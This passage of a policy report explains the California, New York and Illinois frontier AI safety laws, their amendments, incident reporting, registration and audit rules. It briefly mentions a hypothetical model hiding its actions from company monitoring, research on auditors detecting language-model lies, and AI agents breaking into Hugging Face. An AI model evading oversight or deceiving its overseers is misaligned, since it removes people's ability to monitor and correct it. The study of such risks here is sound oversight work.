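|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2026 | Training starts | Have a framework online and in use, notify covered employees of their rights, and run an anonymous reporting channel | Only the notice to employees |
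| July 6 | Staff begin using Alder 2 to write the company's software | Assess and manage the risks of internal use as the framework describes | No |
| August 10 | An outside lab starts testing the model | No transparency report yet, because testing is not deployment | Same position |
| September 15 | Alder sells access to the model | Publish a transparency report by this date, with risk assessments and results | Yes, but only the basic report |
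| October 6 | Three months of internal use have passed | Send OES a summary of any internal-use risk assessment, unless Alder has set another reasonable schedule | No |
| October 12 | Alder weakens a security commitment in its framework | Publish the new version and a justification by November 11 | No |
| November 16 | Engineers discover that the model has been hiding actions from the company's monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Report to OES by December 1, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
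| By March 2, 2027 | A year has passed since Alder adopted its framework | Review the framework and update it as appropriate | No |

The ban on false statements applies throughout. If Alder never deployed the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report, and the public might not learn that the model existed. The framework and confidential reporting requirements would still apply, which makes them the act's main protection against risks from models that companies never deploy.

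### What the late amendments changed

The bill was considerably stronger in the summer of 2025 than when Newsom signed it. The table compares the signed law with the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July, including changes then under way.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
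| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million, with lighter duties below it |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable even without harm | Reportable only if death or injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Cyberattacks | Included a model that assists an attacker | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
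| Internal-use assessments | Public | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after recommendations |
| Reports of catastrophic risk | Protected all employees and some contractors | Protects covered employees only |

One amendment broadened the act by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk, which had been more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, had asked Wiener where that number came from. The final figure was 50. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number."

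Some less visible deletions from the bill also matter to anyone reading a transparency report. The July text would have required developers to disclose how much access outside evaluators had before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the company placed on their work or on what they could reveal. Under the final law, a developer can describe the evaluators' involvement in a sentence. The July text would also have required a developer to explain why it released a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

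Legislators made the changes in late August and on September 5, a week before the Assembly vote. Wiener's office said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but would not say who had asked for which ones. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details.

Critics objected especially to the change on stolen weights. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, said that a theft of weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" because it can lead to the injuries that must occur before the law requires a report. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said that someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. As far as the public record shows, the sponsors have not given a specific reason for the change.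 Protecting trade secrets would be a weak reason, since the reports are confidential and need only a short description.

The sponsors generally argued that a modest law would produce the evidence needed for better ones. Woodside called it "evidence-generating policy" for a field in which nobody knows what the harms will be. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor, said the group's approach to whistleblowers tried to protect the public while taking seriously the labs' fear of losing trade secrets or being unfairly accused. Wiener described the bill as "very light touch" and argued that it would help innovation, because a serious accident could provoke a much harsher reaction.

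The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thought even the final bill was too strict. In a joint letter, they complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, and said 15 days might be too short to investigate an incident. These objections are weaker than they seem because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and a developer can amend its report. Their objection about company size was stronger. They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model, and the final law gives smaller developers few duties and no fines for ignoring them.

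Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without legal requirements, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. ARI quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough."

### What the state must report from January 2027

The first official information about how the act is working is due in January 2027, when OES must begin producing an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed and the attorney general must begin producing one on whistleblower reports from covered employees. Both will go to the legislature and the governor, and will contain only anonymized, aggregated information, without anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

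The first OES report could be nearly empty because the law covers so few companies and defines incidents so narrowly. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the models behaved well, that developers failed to report incidents, or that worrying events fell outside the definitions. Because the report combines incidents, it may also leave out details that other developers would need to avoid the same mistakes.

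The California Department of Technology's first recommendations on the act's definitions are also due by January 1. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. In the Assembly committee's reading, it could also recommend replacing compute with a measure based on capabilities. But the annual review covers only who and what the act regulates, so the department has no specific mandate to propose a broader definition of a critical safety incident.

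A separate report, also due by January 1, would set out a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, but only if the state has funded the work.

State agencies have to decide how to apply the existing rules. Singer and colleagues write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that choices such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to triage incident information could shape California's approach for years. Larger changes need new legislation. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law but predicted that third-party audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

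## New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. That version was closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53, and it included a ban on releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. The replacement copies much of SB 53 but creates a regulator that can write rules.

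### The text passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Developers had to calculate that cost from average US cloud prices at the start of training.

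This would have made coverage depend on the price of renting chips. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours if each chip averages 5 × 10^14 operations a second. The model would have been covered if chips rented for $2 an hour, which puts the run at $111 million, but not if they rented for $1.50, which puts it at $83 million.

The June text also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. It covered the smaller model if the larger one was a frontier model and the computing for the smaller one cost more than $5 million.

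Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show state officials a nearly complete version on request. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to set up safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model committing serious crimes on its own.

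The developer could not have deployed the model if doing so would still have created an unreasonable risk of such harm. This ban would have covered most of the company's own use of the model, which counted as deployment, as it did in SB 1047. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

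When the Senate passed the bill on June 12, its sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, compared it to requiring seat belts and airbags in cars (Gounardes, 2025). The comparison suits the June text better than the final text, which requires no particular level of safety.

### The December signing

A New York governor cannot rewrite a bill, but governors often get changes by signing one after legislative leaders promise to amend it the next year, an arrangement known as a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way on December 19, 2025. In her approval memo, she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also announced a new office to receive developers' reports, according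 to the firm's earlier *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

She signed the June text with its coverage test, duties and penalties unchanged, so commentary from that winter is an unreliable guide to current law. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) summarized the signed text, including the $100 million cost test, while Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* analyzed the promised amendments. Both choices were reasonable at the time, but a reader who finds only the first will prepare for a version of the law that is no longer current.

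### The March 2026 amendment

The amending bill, S. 8828, repealed the entire signed article and replaced it with a new one. The Assembly passed it on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The table compares both New York texts with California's law.

| Subject | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 | SB 53 |
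|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as the amended text |
| Frontier developers below that line | No duties | Basic transparency reports and incident reports | Same as the amended text |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
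| Deploying a model that poses unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| State access to the unredacted safety document | On request | No right in the statute | No right in the statute |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
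| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can therefore publish one set of documents for both states.

The final law replaced a spending test with a revenue test, which moved some companies out of the main tier. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on computing but had almost no revenue would have been a large developer under the June text. Under the final law it has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer and, as in California, faces no fine under the act for ignoring them. The final law also dropped the special treatment of distilled models. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if it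 passes 10^26 operations itself, which few small models will.

The amendment removed the ban on deploying dangerous models. As in California, the only trace of a general duty of care is in the legislature's opening findings. The amendment also deleted the sentence that let the attorney general seek court orders under the act. If a company released a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, New York could penalize the company under the act for breaking its framework or misleading the public, but not for the release itself.

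### The effective date

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, though some sources give other dates. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027, which appears in neither version of the law. Digital Policy Alert lists the act as in force since March 19, 2026. The originally signed text was to take effect that day, the 90th after it became law, and Hochul did not sign the amendment until eight days later.

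Section 3 of S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the original act's 90-day clause with an effective date of January 1, 2027, and section 5 makes that change effective immediately. The new duties take effect on the same date as the original act, so they also begin on January 1, 2027. On a literal reading, the June text was in force for eight days in March 2026 before the amendment postponed it. The state's online copy of one section of the final act, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), is marked "Effective January 1, 2027".

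### Incident reports within 72 hours

New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one, instead of 15 days from discovery. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. If engineers at Alder, the imaginary developer in the SB 53 timeline, found convincing evidence of an incident at noon on a Monday, the report would be due in New York by noon on Thursday.

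The reasonable-belief test makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. But it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, which matters because an engineer may have the facts days before the legal department does.

Like California, New York requires 24-hour notice of incidents that put lives in imminent danger. This notice does not replace the 72-hour report, according to state guidance described in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

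### The office in the Department of Financial Services

Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the department that regulates New York's banks and insurers. On September 21, 2026, Governor Hochul announced the appointment of DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who was previously head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the act, including computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*.

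A new AI research center at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, Infobae reports. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James, who can sue for the act's main penalties, announced a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

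DIGIT has more control than California's Office of Emergency Services over when developers submit summaries of internal-use risk. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule and only has to tell the state, but in New York, DIGIT must agree to it. Under current guidance, large developers must file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. The summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by April 30.

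The office can share incident reports and summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation to share them securely with other states. This would help states without a frontier law, and it would give California earlier notice of incidents, since developers have 15 days to report them there.

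From January 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report with anonymized information about incidents. It can recommend any change to the act, including a broader definition of an incident. California's annual review has no specific mandate to recommend a broader definition.

The final act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labor law already protects workers, including many contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A contractor testing models in New York may therefore have better protection for such reports than one in California.

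### Registration and fees

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, its offices in the state, three contacts and its major owners. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and certain owners from the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the cutoff is 50 percent. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

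This resembles a license, but the act does not let the office refuse a statement because it thinks a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford. If a company doesn't pay its share, the office can also charge it an amount equal to what it owes.

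A developer's share of the office's costs could exceed the maximum fine for a first violation of the main duties. If five developers split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $2.1 million. The act requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether the office should divide costs by revenue, number of models or something else.

Registration may be most useful because DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The public will then have an official list of large frontier developers and won't have to rely on outsiders' estimates of computing power. The registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, and companies have until January 1 to file.

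### How the office can add duties

Legislatures often authorize an agency to fill in a law's details through regulations. A regulation within that authority binds companies much as a statute does, so the agency can change their obligations without another legislative vote. In New York, an agency normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments first. The Department of Financial Services has used this kind of authority before, issuing detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers in 2017 and tightening them in 2023, when it added a duty to report ransom payments within 24 hours.

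The RAISE Act authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules that implement the act and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, including follow-up information after an incident and the transmission of safety frameworks to the office. If the first incident reports were too brief to explain what had gone wrong, for example, DIGIT could propose a rule requiring a second report on the causes a month later. California would probably need a new statute to make that change. A rule might also require developers to send DIGIT their unredacted frameworks, which would restore some of the access that the amendment removed, but the act does not specify whether the office could demand them.

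DIGIT cannot change by rule what the statute fixes, such as the compute threshold, the revenue test, the maximum penalties or the definition of a critical safety incident. Its power over reporting and publication also seems too narrow to bring back the ban on deployment. A developer could challenge a rule that exceeded DIGIT's authority, and New York courts do strike down such rules. In 2014 the state's highest court threw out New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made policy that belonged to elected lawmakers. A future administration could also repeal DIGIT's rules without asking the legislature.

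DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any regulations as of early December 2026. It has issued guidance, such as the quarterly filing dates, which explains how the office interprets the act but does not have the force of a regulation.

### Scope, exemptions and federal substitutes

The act requires some connection to New York, which matters most for models that companies use only internally. If a developer trained a model in Texas and only its staff in California used it, the law would probably not apply, but it probably would if employees in a Manhattan office also used the model.

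Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt to the extent that they do academic research on AI. Empire AI, a consortium that runs a shared computing center for researchers in the state, is also exempt. The June text exempted accredited colleges anywhere. Few universities could afford to train a model of this size, so the narrower wording makes little difference today.

Like California, New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, but DIGIT must first designate the standard by regulation. Unlike California, New York would then require developers to send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when they send it to federal authorities. The substitution covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to register, publish their frameworks and file their quarterly summaries.

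### The proposed RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, partly to reach well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. Covered developers would have to report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated and let state-licensed examiners evaluate their safety practices.

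The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. Ben Snyder of Encode, which also sponsored SB 53, told StateScoop that companies are developing AI faster than they are learning to make it safe.

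Hochul has not ruled out going further than the current act. In September she said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler). In November she said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

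## Illinois's audit requirement and California's rules for AI auditors

California and New York require large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks but don't send anyone to check that they do. Illinois will require these developers to hire an outside auditor every year under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously and was opposed by only five senators, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

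California approached the problem from the other end two months later, with rules about who may audit AI.

### What the Illinois audit covers

Most of SB 315 repeats the earlier laws, including their thresholds, their framework and New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The main addition is an audit of a large developer's compliance with Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and false statements.

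The audit doesn't directly cover incident reporting, registration or whistleblower protection, because they are in other sections of the act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the act's obligations in general, which is broader than the text. An auditor of the imaginary developer Alder would examine its procedure for recognizing incidents, because the framework must describe one, but would not have to check whether Alder had reported a particular incident on time.

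Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor arguably has to compare what executives say in interviews and blog posts with the company's records.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States that phrase usually means the accounting profession's rules for auditing financial statements, and frontier AI has no equivalent. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", a term the act does not define.

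### Which duties begin in 2027 and which in 2028

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois act's requirements take effect. The comparison chart in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists only the disclosure statement, a form of registration, under 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine also includes the whistleblower duties in that year. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most of the act takes effect in 2027, and only the framework and audit requirements in 2028.

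Wilson Sonsini is right, because Section 99 of the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed says the whole act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A duty starts later only if its own clause says so, and only two of the developers' duties have such a clause.

| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Transparency reports | January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | January 1, 2027 |
| Ban on false or misleading statements | January 1, 2027 |
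| Incident reports | January 1, 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | January 1, 2027 |
| Registration and fees | January 1, 2027 |
| Frontier AI framework | January 1, 2028 |
| Independent audit | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, if that is later |

In 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency report to summarize the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, but won't yet require the framework itself. These companies already have one because of SB 53, so they should expect to include the summaries from the start.

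The first useful audit reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. The act requires a developer to retain an auditor annually from January 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor who began that month would also have almost no history of compliance with the Illinois framework rule to examine.

### Access, independence and publication

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The state has no such right to the unredacted framework, so the auditor will see more than the regulator. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and removal of material.

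The act does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the model. A developer could argue that a model is not a "material", or that an auditor can check compliance from documents alone. The developer and auditor will probably settle this in their contract, and the developer has the stronger position because it chooses the auditor.

Independence mainly means that the developer and its auditor have no financial interest in each other. Alder couldn't hire a firm that owned its shares, and it couldn't make any of the fee depend on the result. But Alder selects and pays the auditor, and the act does not limit how many years it can use the same firm or how much of the firm's income can come from one client. It is also unclear whether an accounting firm has a "financial interest" in Alder if it earns consulting fees by helping other companies use Alder's models.

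The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the method and the kinds of information reviewed.

The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a copy that the developer has redacted, and sends that copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The act gives neither office a right to demand the full text, although an attorney general who sued could ask the court for it.

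A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. The act does not penalize a bad audit result, but it does penalize a developer for violating its own framework, so an accurate report of a material deviation would give the attorney general much of the evidence needed for a case. This gives developers a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. The act sets no penalty for careless auditing, and the state does not approve auditors in advance.

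### Complying with a framework and being safe

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and how the company carries it out are good enough for the risks. Illinois requires only a compliance review.

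Suppose Alder's framework promises to give each new model a multiple-choice biology test and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80 percent. Its next model scores 74 percent. Staff record the result, the right manager approves the release, and the transparency report describes the test accurately. Alder passes its audit because it has kept every promise. Outside safety testers then spend two weeks with the model, and it fails their evaluation because it reliably corrects novices' mistakes in planning dangerous laboratory work, an ability the multiple-choice test did not measure.

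Conversely, Alder would fail the audit if it released a harmless model without running the promised test.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, acknowledged this gap when Pritzker signed it. He told Dougherty that outside judgments about whether a model is ready for release should come next. Anthropic has asked for something similar. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold, with the power to block a release, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under the company's accompanying proposal, evaluators would publish their own view of whether a developer's risk report is adequate.

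A compliance audit is still useful. It would catch a company that skipped its tests. It may also make staff more careful beforehand, since research on other kinds of audit has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect one. An audit also makes a framework's weaknesses easier to see, because if it ruled out poor execution at Alder, critics could focus on the company's choice of test.

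### How an auditor checks a framework

Frameworks are often too general to audit directly. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each promise into controls, which are specific actions that an auditor can verify. If a developer promises to protect model weights, for example, the controls might be a quarterly review of who has access and a second person's approval for every copy. The auditor then looks for evidence that each control exists and works.

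That evidence can come from policies, organization charts, internal reports, interviews, or the computer systems themselves. Policies are the easiest to review, but they show only what the company intended. An access log can show that an engineer copied the weights without approval.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to show how much an audit proves. The first level reflects the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system. The second requires more confidential information and covers risks across the company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, but the paper considers neither of the top two levels technically feasible yet. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.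 Illinois's requirement to assess internal controls fits the second level, but an auditor with only "reasonably necessary" access could produce a much weaker audit.

Few outside evaluators worked at even the first level when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Most had the same access as ordinary users, and they usually assessed a model only once, though the company kept changing it afterward. The researchers therefore want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. An annual Illinois report could be out of date within weeks if Alder released a new model or reorganized its safety team.

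### How much access, data and compute auditors need

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an audit improves with more access and whether other resources can make up for less access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal workings each probe had access to, how many queries or responses it had, and how large it was, as a measure of compute.

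The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Data mattered most for this task. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference between the groups is visible in the model's answers.

Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, however much data or compute it had. Access to the model's raw score improved the probe's result by 0.08 on average, and access to the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation) improved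 it by roughly another 0.11 in total.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On average, a probe with no hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

These results suggest that a developer could compromise by revealing a small part of a model's internals and supplying plenty of data. But even with full access and the most data, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, so an auditor with excellent access could still miss a new form of deception.

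The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, so the exact figures won't apply to a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test the document-based work that will make up much of an Illinois audit. Their second task is still relevant to that work, because an auditor who sees only the answers a developer passes on may have no way to tell that they are false. Even METR's investigators, who examined the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, could not query the main model involved.

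### California's register and verification organizations

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organization," for auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for the status, application requirements, and procedures for suspending or removing an organization. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

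The act sets a January 2028 deadline for the criteria but no date for approving the first organization. Illinois's audit duty starts the same day as that deadline, so developers will probably have to choose their first auditors without these approvals to show who is qualified.

Developers don't have to hire a verification organization. Early versions of SB 813 would have given them a much stronger incentive to do so, by letting a certified developer use its certificate as a defense against injury lawsuits. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the legislature then dropped that too. Under the final act, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant in court but not conclusive. A company can use it as evidence of care, but an injured person can still argue that the auditor missed something.

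The legislature also removed a proposed commission that would have written two sets of safety standards, one for minimum compliance and one for better practice. The agency now has to consider existing standards, which is a problem because the field has so few. A federal draft bill from June 2026 would also use verification organizations, but would require large developers to hire them.

The companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by January 1, 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The rule covers all kinds of AI, so it would apply to audits of hiring software as well as audits of compliance with SB 53. The details required for registration refer to California laws, and it is uncertain whether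 an auditor working in San Francisco on an Illinois audit would have to register.

AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's:

- An auditor may not have any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee is allowed.
- It may not audit a system or process that it helped design or run.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
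- Nobody conducting an audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.

An earlier draft would have extended the job ban until 12 months after the audit. Without that extension, an auditor could give a company a favorable report and apply for a job there within days. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

Registered auditors must also describe what they could not assess and any material gaps in their access. Illinois requires a description of the information reviewed but not of what was missing, so a reader of an Illinois report may have to guess whether the auditor never asked for the access logs or was refused them.

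### What happened with New York City's bias audits

New York City has required AI audits on a smaller scale since July 2023. Employers there may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year, and they must post a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply.

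A team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. The team therefore could not tell whether an employer without a report was breaking the law or was not covered by it.

Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

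Illinois avoids part of this problem because a missing audit should be obvious. The law covers developers based on their revenue and training compute, which are harder to dispute than the importance of a hiring tool, and the state will publish a list of registered developers. A superficial audit will be harder to spot, especially if parts of it are redacted.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with a specialist evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research. Illinois allows this by letting auditors contract with experts. The small number of large frontier developers also helps, because the state needs perhaps a dozen good audits a year.

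But having so few clients threatens auditors' independence, because an auditor that loses one developer might lose a large share of its income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds, as warnings about audit firms that depend on a few large clients. They want a supervisory body like the one that oversees auditors of US public companies, and alternatives to having developers pay for audits. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organizations that could gain business from compulsory audits, though these proposals would also constrain those organizations.

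Industry groups also object to the lack of standards. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, told Illinois lawmakers that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. This objection is stronger against a safety evaluation than against a compliance audit, since whether Alder ran a promised test is mostly a factual question. But the objection is harder to answer when a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, because two auditors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and the company could shop for the more generous one.

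In a letter opposing California's AB 1405, TechNet, the state Chamber of Commerce and other groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors lacked rules of professional conduct. The bill, now law, imposes such rules. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the missing framework for auditors, rather than a lack of interest. But waiting for mature standards delays them, because auditors develop standards partly by doing audits.

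Confidentiality is a more serious concern. An auditor who learns how a company protects its model weights also learns where the protection is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, limiting what each can see, logging the files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room. Banks and cloud providers already let private firms inspect their security this way. Inspections can also find weaknesses before attackers do.

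Strict secrecy can also make an audit hard to check. Illinois lets a developer stop the auditor from copying or keeping documents, but California will require registered auditors to keep the evidence behind their conclusions for at least 10 years. If both laws applied to the same audit, the auditor would need the developer's permission to keep the evidence California requires.

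## What the federal executive has done since 2025

A president cannot repeal a state law or order a state to stop enforcing one, but the executive branch can sue the state, attach conditions to federal grants where Congress allows it, interpret the statutes that federal agencies enforce, and ask Congress to preempt state law. President Trump tried all four in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025.

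### The case for one national standard

Trump argued in the order (Federal Register, 2025) that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He also argued that some laws force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that the United States is racing adversaries for supremacy in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the result of varying state laws an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

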